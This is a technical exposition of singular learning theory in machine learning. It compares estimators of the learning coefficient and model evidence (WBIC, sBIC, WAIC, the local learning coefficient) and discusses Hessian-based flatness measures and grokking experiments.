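The random term arises because noise in the data makes some nearly optimal parameters fit better than others. It vanishes in models where each such parameter has a mirror image on which the noise has the opposite effect. The product model is one example, because changing the sign of a turns ab into −ab. In the three-parameter network with λ = 3/4, the term does not vanish, and at n = 1,000 its standard deviation could be as large as 1.6, compared with 5.2 for λ log n.

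WBIC also misses the multiplicity term. In the product model with a sample mean of zero, the exact WBIC penalty is 2.35 at a thousand observations, compared with a true penalty of 1.82. It is 5.80 compared with 4.66 at a million, and 9.27 compared with 7.74 at a billion. WBIC is far more accurate than BIC here, but its error still grows roughly like log log n. At a million observations, WBIC's inverse temperature, 1/log n, is 0.072, while β*, the value that would give the true penalty, is 0.090.

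Comparing two temperatures gives an estimate of λ itself:

λ ≈ (E_β₁[nLₙ] − E_β₂[nLₙ]) / (1/β₁ − 1/β₂).

Watanabe estimated λ from posterior averages at two inverse temperatures, β₁ = 1/log n and β₂ = 1.5/log n, and obtained both averages by reweighting one set of draws. The multiplicity also distorts this estimate. In the product model with a million observations, the estimate is 0.41, while the true λ is 0.5.

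Watanabe tried both formulas on reduced-rank regression, which predicts several outputs through a matrix of limited rank. He generated 100 datasets of 500 observations each, with six inputs, six outputs and a true rank of 3. For every rank from 1 to 6, he kept 2,000 draws from the tempered posterior.

| Rank of model | Average WBIC, relative to rank 3 | Theoretical λ | Average estimate of λ (standard deviation) |
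|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17,828.7 | 5.5 | 5.50 (0.19) |
| 2 | 3,017.9 | 10 | 9.93 (0.32) |
| 3 | 0 | 13.5 | 13.44 (0.47) |
| 4 | 6.8 | 15 | 14.69 (0.60) |
| 5 | 12.2 | 16 | 15.74 (0.66) |
| 6 | 16.6 | 17 | 16.53 (0.88) |

WBIC chose rank 3 every time. Almost any criterion would reject ranks 1 and 2 because they fit so badly. Rank 4 was the harder comparison, and the average margin there was 6.8, with a standard deviation of 1.8. The setting was also favourable, because the random term is always zero in reduced-rank regression.

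### How the prior affects WBIC

Friel and colleagues tested WBIC on models whose evidence they could calculate exactly or estimate by other means, and found that it tends to overstate the evidence, especially with vague priors and small samples. One example is a normal model with unknown mean and known variance 1, a normal prior on the mean with variance v, and 50 observations that average zero. With v = 1,000, their formulas give a true penalty of 5.4 and a WBIC penalty of 2.0, so WBIC overstates the evidence by a factor of about 30. With v = 1, the two penalties differ by only 0.15. The error is larger with a vague prior because widening the prior further lowers the evidence, by putting less mass near the truth, but barely changes the tempered posterior that WBIC uses.

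These errors partly cancel in comparisons between similar models. Friel and colleagues used 42 samples of pine wood to compare two regressions that predict the wood's strength from different measures of density. WBIC overestimated both log evidences by about 1.8. The estimated ratio of the two evidences averaged 4,469, close to the exact value of 4,554.

The cancellation was weaker in a logistic regression for diabetes among 532 women. With a vague prior, WBIC gave log evidences for the two best models that were about 6 higher than the Laplace approximation's. It estimated the ratio of the two evidences as 9.3, compared with 14.0 from a long benchmark run. With what the paper describes as a unit information prior, which carries as much information as a single observation, WBIC agreed with most other methods to two decimal places. That agreement is weak evidence for WBIC. The paper gives the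 prior's covariance as (XᵀX)⁻¹/n, where X is the matrix of predictors, and a prior that narrow carries more information than n² observations. If Friel and colleagues used it as written, the likelihood hardly varied across the prior, so the methods should have agreed anyway.

### Putting λ back in

Drton and Plummer used another approach, for models where mathematicians have already worked out λ. In a reduced-rank regression with five outputs and three inputs, for instance, the rank-3 model has λ = 4.5 if the true rank is 0 and λ = 7.5 if it is 3. Estimating the true rank and inserting the matching λ doesn't work well, because λ jumps between values and a small error in the estimated rank can change it a lot.

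Their criterion, sBIC, instead averages over the submodels that might contain the truth. For model i and each such submodel j, they compute the maximised likelihood times (log n)^(m−1)/n^λ, using the λ and m that hold when the truth is a typical member of j. The evidence for model i is then the average of these values, weighted by the posterior probabilities of the submodels. Those probabilities depend on the evidences, so Drton and Plummer treat the evidences as unknowns in a system of equations and solve it from the smallest model upward. Each step is a quadratic equation with exactly one positive solution. They prove that sBIC differs from the log evidence by a bounded amount under suitable conditions, and that it reduces to BIC for regular models.

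Drton and Plummer compared the criteria on simulated regressions with ten outputs, fifteen inputs and a true rank of 5. With 300 observations, sBIC found the right rank in the vast majority of 200 datasets, while BIC chose rank 3 or 4 in nearly all of them. With 1,000 observations, both were almost always right. The ranks WBIC selected varied more, but Drton and Plummer don't count this heavily against it, because they used the default prior from Watanabe's code and a better-chosen one would have helped.

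Few models have known values of λ, so Toru Imai looked for a better way to estimate it. In the gamma approximation above, nK has variance λ/β², so β² times the variance of nLₙ over the tempered posterior estimates λ. In *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, Imai tested this on the two-component mixture with data from a single normal distribution, where λ = 0.75. Over 1,000 simulated datasets, the estimates averaged 0.835 at n = 50 and 0.764 at n = 1,000. Their standard deviation was about 0.14 at both sizes, because it shrinks only like 1/√(log n). Averaging the estimates over 100 simulated datasets reduced the standard deviation to 0.013.

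The two-temperature formula did nearly as well with a separate Markov chain at each temperature. When Imai reweighted a single chain, as Watanabe had, the average at n = 1,000 was 1.03 for β₂ = 2/log n and 1.43 for β₂ = 1.1/log n. These figures are hard to explain because reweighting is exact apart from sampling error, and the reweighted formula turns into the variance formula as the two temperatures approach each other, so the two formulas should have given nearly the same estimate.

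Imai then replaced the known values in sBIC with averaged estimates. For choosing the number of components in small samples from a two-component binomial mixture, this version worked about as well as sBIC with tight theoretical bounds on λ, and better than WBIC.

### Variational bounds

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The analyst picks a family of simple distributions and finds the member closest to the posterior, which also yields a lower bound on the log evidence. The common mean-field version uses distributions whose coordinates are all independent. *Evidence bounds in singular models* (Bhattacharya, Pati and Plummer, 2020) proves that the mean-field bound has the correct λ log n term when K is a product of powers of the coordinates, with an error of at most order log log n. This holds even though independent coordinates seem a poor fit for a cross-shaped posterior.

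The product model already has this form. If a and b follow independent normal distributions around zero, the bound depends only on the product of their standard deviations and is tightest when that product is n^(−1/2). With a million observations and a sample mean of zero, the bound on the penalty is 5.96, close to WBIC's 5.80. For most other models, the theorem applies only after a resolution of singularities, which analysts rarely have. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that mean-field inference in a network's original weights will recover λ.

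### WAIC and cross-validation

WAIC needs only draws from the ordinary posterior. Let T be the training loss of the averaged prediction, that is, the average over the data of −log E[p(Xᵢ|w)], where E is the posterior average. Let V be the sum over the data of the posterior variance of log p(Xᵢ|w). Then

WAIC = T + V/n.

The training loss underestimates the loss on new data because the posterior is fitted to the same data used to compute it, and adding V/n corrects for this. In a regular model that contains the truth, V tends to the number of parameters d, and WAIC agrees to leading order with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds d/n to the best-fit loss.

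Leave-one-out cross-validation estimates the same quantity by predicting each observation from all the others. Removing Xᵢ from the posterior amounts to dividing by p(Xᵢ|w), so the probability of Xᵢ given the remaining data is 1/E[1/p(Xᵢ|w)], and the cross-validation loss is the average of log E[1/p(Xᵢ|w)]. The expansions of this loss and WAIC in the posterior cumulants of log p(Xᵢ|w) (the mean, the variance and their higher-order analogues) agree up to the third cumulant. At the fourth, they differ by one twelfth of the average fourth cumulant, which is of order 1/n². *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2010) proved that this holds for singular models too.

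He also proved that the cross-validation error and the prediction error, both measured relative to the best possible prediction, add up to 2λ/n plus smaller terms. The sum is nearly constant, so in datasets where the model predicts unusually badly, its cross-validation and WAIC scores are unusually good. Both scores are right on average, but the model with the lowest score does not necessarily have the lowest prediction loss.

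Watanabe fitted a tanh network with three inputs, three hidden units and three outputs (18 parameters) to data from a network with one hidden unit. Over 100 datasets of 200 observations each, the prediction error averaged 0.0264, WAIC's estimate of it 0.0278 and the cross-validation estimate 0.0298. WAIC had a correlation of 0.996 with cross-validation and −0.873 with the prediction error. Its standard deviation was 0.0134, about half its mean, so a single dataset gives only a rough estimate. The estimated λ was 5.6, compared with 9 for a regular model with 18 parameters.

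The deviance information criterion (DIC), a popular alternative, failed badly in the same experiment, with an average of −35.1. DIC evaluates the fit at the posterior mean of the parameters, which in a singular model can lie far from every parameter value that fits well.

The equivalence between WAIC and cross-validation is a large-sample result. Aki Vehtari, Andrew Gelman and Jonah Gabry argued in 2017 that cross-validation by importance sampling is more reliable than WAIC when the prior is weak or some observations are influential. Then log p(Xᵢ|w) varies widely over the posterior, and the higher cumulants matter. The plain importance weights, 1/p(Xᵢ|w), can also have infinite variance, so their method smooths the largest weights and flags the observations for which the estimate is still unreliable. Both methods use the same posterior draws, so WAIC saves little computation.

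Watanabe's proof also assumes independent observations. *On WAIC for Dependent Data* (2026) proposes a version of WAIC for dependent data, with a covariance correction that can be computed in linear time.

### What each method costs

| Aim | Method | Sampling needed | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate free energy | Thermodynamic integration | One run at each of many temperatures | Enough temperatures, including ones near the prior |
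| Quick free energy | WBIC | One run at β = 1/log n | A reasonably informative prior |
| Free energy without sampling | sBIC | None, only a maximum-likelihood fit per model | Known values or bounds for λ |
| Bound on the free energy | Mean-field inference | None, only optimisation | Suitable coordinates, for the λ guarantee |
| Prediction loss | WAIC or importance-sampled cross-validation | One run at β = 1 | No overly influential observations |
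| Prediction loss when importance sampling fails | Exact leave-one-out cross-validation | One run per observation | Time |

In the diabetes test, WBIC took 17 times as long as the Laplace approximation, and thermodynamic integration took 184 times as long. Computing both WBIC and WAIC usually takes two sampling runs, because the two criteria use different temperatures. For a large neural network, even one run that explores the whole posterior is impractical, so researchers sample only near a single trained solution.

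## The dispute over Hessian-based measures of flatness and complexity

The usual way to describe the region around a trained solution is through the Hessian of the loss there. Each eigenvalue of this matrix measures how sharply the loss curves upward in one direction. Researchers summarise the eigenvalues in four main ways:

- The trace is their sum.
- The largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the steepest direction.
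- The log-determinant is the sum of their logarithms, and half of it appears in the Laplace approximation.
- The rank is the number of eigenvalues that are not zero.

A minimum of the loss is called flat if the curvature there is small, and sharp if it is large. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in the 1990s that flat minima should generalize better, meaning that the loss on new data should stay closer to the training loss. The weights at a flat minimum can vary a lot without harming the fit, so they take fewer bits to specify, which makes the solution simpler. The Laplace approximation also favors flat minima, because a smaller Hessian determinant lowers the free energy. In 2017 Nitish Keskar and colleagues supported the argument with experiments in which training with large batches tended to end in sharp minima and the resulting networks generalized worse.

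### Objections to the Hessian measures

As in the Laplace approximation, one zero eigenvalue makes the log-determinant infinite. The common fix is to use ½ log det(H/α + I) for some positive α, which is always finite but depends on α. Making α ten times smaller adds about 1.15 for every eigenvalue well above α, so the choice of α can change which of two solutions looks simpler.

A different problem with the trace and the largest eigenvalue is that they can change while the predictions stay the same. In the product model, the Hessian of K at the point (t, 0) has eigenvalues 0 and t², so both measures equal t². Moving from t = 0.1 to t = 1 makes the minimum a hundred times sharper, yet the distribution is the same and λ is 1/2 for every t. Laurent Dinh and colleagues made this argument for deep networks in 2017, showing that rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can make a good minimum arbitrarily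 sharp without changing the network's function.

Such rescalings do not change the rank, but like every other function of the Hessian, the rank does not capture higher-order terms. The second derivative at 0 is zero for both K = w⁴ and K = w⁶, but λ is 1/4 for the first and 1/6 for the second. The parameters with K ≤ 0.000001 extend to about 0.03 on either side of zero in the first model and to 0.1 in the second.

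### The soft rank

Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, agree that the trace and the largest eigenvalue are poor measures, but they defend another function of the Hessian. Suppose training includes weight decay, a penalty of (α/2)|w|² on the size of the weights. The soft rank is

Tr(H(H + αI)⁻¹) = Σ hᵢ/(hᵢ + α),

where the hᵢ are the eigenvalues of H without the penalty. An eigenvalue far above α counts as about 1, and one far below α as about 0.

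Their theorem concerns the generalization gap, the expected loss on new data minus the training loss. It assumes a standard loss such as squared error or cross-entropy, a single optimal parameter, and a calibrated network, whose predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies. The network's errors and its confidence must also be uncorrelated with the derivatives of its outputs. Under these conditions the Hessian, the Fisher matrix F and the covariance C of the loss gradients are equal.

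By a classical result, n times the expected gap then converges to the trace of the gradient covariance times the inverse Hessian, both including the penalty. Weight decay changes the Hessian to F + αI and cannot increase the covariance, so the limit is at most the soft rank. If the optimal weights stay bounded as α shrinks, the limit and the soft rank agree up to an error of order α.

Shoham and colleagues also reply to Dinh that rescaling the layers leaves the fit unchanged but alters the weight penalty, so the rescaled network is usually no longer a minimum of the training objective. As α goes to zero, the soft rank tends to the ordinary rank, which rescaling doesn't affect.

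In the product model, whether the soft rank at the true optimum is correct depends on how α scales with n. With α fixed, only the crossing point minimises the expected penalised loss, and the soft rank there is 0. This is correct because, for large n, the fitted a and b are almost always exactly zero, so there is no overfitting. But a fixed Gaussian prior corresponds to an α that shrinks like 1/n. The noise in the sample mean then outweighs the penalty, the fitted product ab follows the sample mean, and n times the gap tends to 1, which is 2λ. The soft rank at the true optimum is still 0, but the soft rank calculated from the Fisher matrix at the fitted parameters tends to 1, so the measure can work in practice outside the setting of the theorem.

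Shoham and colleagues trained three small architectures on the image datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, varying the training-set size, learning rate, batch size and weight decay. They computed each measure from the Fisher matrix on the training data. Kendall's τ measures how similarly two quantities rank the networks, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no association.

| Measure | Kendall's τ with the generalization gap |
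|---|---|
| Soft rank | 0.84 |
| Log-determinant with α added | 0.82 |
| Soft rank, with a cheaper block approximation of F | 0.78 |
| Soft rank, using only the diagonal of F | 0.68 |
| Trace | 0.28 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.08 |

The comparison somewhat favours the measures in the first four rows because, unlike the trace and the largest eigenvalue, they include the weight decay, which varied between runs and itself affects generalization. The soft rank and the log-determinant also performed almost equally well, so the experiment supports a family of measures more than the soft rank in particular.

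For a network that isn't calibrated, their estimate of the gap multiplies the soft rank by Tr(C)/Tr(F), which compares the network's errors with its uncertainty. If the network is overfitted, this ratio is close to zero on the training data and may be very large on new data. So only the soft rank can be estimated from training data, and that estimate becomes less reliable as overfitting gets worse.

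### How the rank and λ are related

Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, prove that at any local minimum of an analytic expected loss, the rank of the Hessian is at most 2λ, with λ computed over parameters near that minimum. They change coordinates so that the excess loss becomes |u|² plus a nonnegative remainder that depends only on the other coordinates and has no quadratic part. If the rank is r, the first term alone would give λ = r/2. Adding the remainder can only shrink the set of parameters with low excess loss, so λ is at least r/2. The soft rank never exceeds the rank, so it is also at most 2λ.

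They checked the bound using a reduced-rank regression model with three inputs, two hidden units and ten outputs, which has 26 parameters. The true matrix has rank 1, so one hidden unit is unnecessary, and there are several ways to make its contribution zero.

| State of the spare hidden unit | Rank of the Hessian | 2λ |
|---|---|---|
| Input weights zero, output weights not | 14 | 14 |
| Output weights zero, input weights not | 21 | 21 |
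| Both zero | 12 | 14 |

In the last case, the spare unit affects the predictions only through products of two small weights, as at the crossing point of the product model. These products enter the loss at fourth order, so they don't affect the Hessian, but they add 2 to 2λ. The last solution is therefore the simplest of the three by Hessian rank, but ties with the first by λ.

Muta and Imaizumi tested three solutions of a three-layer linear network, and the rank equals 2λ at all of them. The paper prints λ = 1/2 for one solution, which would violate the bound, but its own formula gives 1. For small networks with GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU, they had to estimate λ by sampling, and 2λ roughly bounded the number of large eigenvalues. Results for ReLU networks, which are not analytic, did not clearly support the bound.

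The paper also derives a bound on the generalization gap that scales as √(λ/n) near a solution. This is weaker evidence for λ than it seems, because the proof first obtains the bound with the Hessian's rank and then replaces the rank with 2λ, which is at least as large and so cannot tighten the bound.

For some networks, counting parameters and subtracting symmetries gives λ exactly. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* considers networks whose activation function is a power, such as x² or x³. Let d be the number of parameters minus the number of independent continuous symmetries, such as rescalings. Suppose that no network with inactive or redundant units can produce the true function, and that at every parameter that does produce it, small changes in the d remaining directions have linearly independent effects on the output. Then λ = d/2 and m = 1.

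This is true even at some points where the set of functions the network can express crosses itself. λ need not drop there because it depends only on the functions expressed near a single parameter, and these lie on only one of the crossing branches. The paper gives an example with d = 8 and λ = 4. If the outputs respond to only r < d directions at some interior parameter, the local λ is at most (d + r)/4. Together with Muta and Imaizumi's bound, this confines the local λ to a narrow range. With d = 8 and r = 6, it must lie between 3 and 3.5, whereas counting would give 4.

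### The local learning coefficient

The exact value of λ can't be computed for most networks in practical use, so *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) developed a way to estimate it near a single trained solution w*. The local learning coefficient is the exponent λ in the volume law, applied only to parameters in a small ball around w*. When m = 1, it is the number of extra bits needed to specify a good parameter each time the tolerance is halved. Like λ, it doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

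Their estimator adapts WBIC to one neighbourhood:

1. Train the network to w* and record its loss Lₙ(w*).
2. Draw parameters from the density proportional to exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²), with β = 1/log n. The second term keeps the draws close to w*.
3. Average the loss over the draws. The estimate is nβ times the amount by which this average exceeds Lₙ(w*).

The sampler in step 2 is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step moves the weights down the loss gradient on a small batch of data, pulls them back towards w*, and adds Gaussian noise. A draw takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training.

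This estimator is closely related to the soft rank, despite the dispute. If the loss is exactly quadratic around w*, an eigenvalue h contributes ½ h/(h + γ log n/n) to the estimate. The total is therefore half the soft rank, with γ log n/n in place of the weight decay α. This relationship fails only where the loss is not quadratic. For a minimum shaped like w⁴, the estimate is about 1/4 when n is large enough, while the soft rank is 0.

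In the same formula, the threshold for counting an eigenvalue depends on γ. With 50,000 training examples, it is about 0.0002 for γ = 1 and about 0.02 for γ = 100, so the two settings can give quite different estimates for a network with many small eigenvalues. The step size and the number of draws also affect the estimate. If training stopped before reaching a minimum, the sampler may find losses lower than Lₙ(w*), which can make the estimate negative.

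Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, for which Miki Aoyagi had derived exact values. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters, including at solutions that gradient descent had found. This is a strong test of whether the estimator works at scale, but the geometry is less demanding because these networks have no nonlinear activations and their loss is a polynomial in the weights.

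They then trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimated λ and raised test accuracy, although the training loss reached zero in most runs. Nobody knows the true λ of these networks, so the estimates are mainly useful for comparing similar runs. These results also don't resolve the finite-data objection, since an estimate can be useful without being close to the limiting value at a singularity.

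### Sharpness and grokking in 2026

Grokking is generalization that occurs long after a network has fitted its training data. It lets researchers compare a memorizing solution and a generalizing one within a single training run. The standard task is modular addition, where the network must learn a + b mod p from a fraction of all pairs (a, b).

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, trained networks with a quadratic activation and 1,024 hidden units on addition mod 53, with 100 random seeds. They tracked the trace of the Hessian and the estimated λ, which they calculated from the training data alone. Both rose to a peak before the network began to generalize and fell during the transition. Afterwards, λ kept falling to a plateau while the trace began to rise. They interpret this to mean that weight decay kept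 simplifying the network while the directions still in use became sharper.

However, the evidence that λ falls is experimental, and the paper's formulas don't explain the fall. For this network they give 80,896 for a generic generalizing solution and at most 27,136 for a memorizing one, although a fall in λ would require the memorizing solution to have the higher value. The two figures aren't comparable, because the calculation for the memorizing solution holds the input weights fixed and so counts only the output weights. The paper also acknowledges that a generalizing solution with fewer distinct units would have a lower λ.

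Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, intervened on flatness directly by training one- and two-layer transformers on addition mod 97 and mod 113 with sharpness-aware minimization, which minimizes the highest loss within a small radius of the current weights. With this method alone, none of 180 runs generalized, though their solutions were the flattest in the study. With weight decay, 99% of 200 runs generalized, and their solutions were much sharper. In one setting, the average largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was 0.055 with weight decay and 0.0007 with sharpness-aware minimization at the smallest radius.

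Flatness was clearly not enough to produce generalization here. The size of the difference is harder to interpret, because the curvature of the cross-entropy loss also shrinks as a network becomes more confident, and nothing limits confidence without weight decay. Flatness seemed to help when combined with weight decay. The combination generalized in as little as about a quarter of the epochs that weight decay alone needed, although each sharpness-aware step needs an extra pass through the network.

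Harwani also constructs a memorizing and a generalizing ReLU network with exactly the same trace. The inputs are lists of d signs, and the label is the product of the first two. The memorizing network has one hidden unit for each of n training examples, while the generalizing one has a unit for each pattern of the first C signs. With enough data, the generalizing network has the smaller weight norm, so weight decay tends to favour it.

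The rank of the Hessian also differs between the two networks, although this isn't part of the theorem. It is n for the memorizing network and at most 2^C(d − C + 1) for the generalizing one. With d = 20, C = 2 and n = 1,000, the ranks are 1,000 and at most 76. The construction is therefore evidence against the trace, but not against every Hessian-based measure.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, combined four measures of sharpness with four of complexity and tested all sixteen pairs on image classifiers. They predicted that a network both less sharp and less complex than another would have the smaller generalization gap, and counted how often this prediction failed. To reduce the rescaling problem, they measured curvature relative to the size of each weight. They also measured sharpness at a finite scale, recording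 how much the loss increased when they changed the weights by amounts comparable to half their size.

For ResNet18 without batch normalisation (a step that rescales a layer's activations), the prediction failed in 49.5% of cases when they paired the Hessian trace with the norm of the weights, and in 3.4% when they used the finite-scale version of the trace. When they instead measured complexity by the size of the network's outputs (the output norm), the failure rate fell from 4.1% to 1.5%. When they pooled networks from different architectures and optimizers, the prediction based on finite-scale sharpness failed in 6.6% of cases with the output norm and 27.0% with the weight norm. The output norm still failed in 31.3% of cases for WideResNet without batch normalisation, and no other pair did well there.

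These results suggest that the quadratic approximation leaves out something important about the surrounding loss. Cheng and colleagues didn't measure λ, so the results are not direct evidence for it. In theory, λ describes the limit of very small tolerances, whereas their best results came from large changes to the weights.

### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

Singular learning theory describes a posterior over parameters, but engineers train networks by gradient descent, which produces a single setting of the parameters. Among equally good fits, the posterior comes to favour the region with the lowest λ, but gradient descent need not go there. Cullen and colleagues cite earlier work in which noisy gradient descent with a constant step size behaves approximately like sampling from a posterior, but they call a complete theoretical connection an open problem. In *Math for AI Safety*,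 an invitation to mathematicians, Levine (2026) asks the wider question of which algorithm training selects from the many that fit the training data.

In the product model, training can end away from the point where the posterior concentrates. If the sample mean is zero and training follows the exact gradient in very small steps, a² − b² stays nearly constant. A run that starts at (1, 0.5) therefore ends near (0.87, 0), while the posterior concentrates at the crossing point, (0, 0).

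Now suppose training uses one new observation x at a time, with step size η. Each update multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − η²(x − ab)², which is about 1 − η² on average. The noise therefore moves the parameters towards the crossing as well. With η = 0.01, a² − b² halves about every 7,000 steps. How close a run gets to the crossing depends on its step size and length, neither of which appears in the definition of λ.
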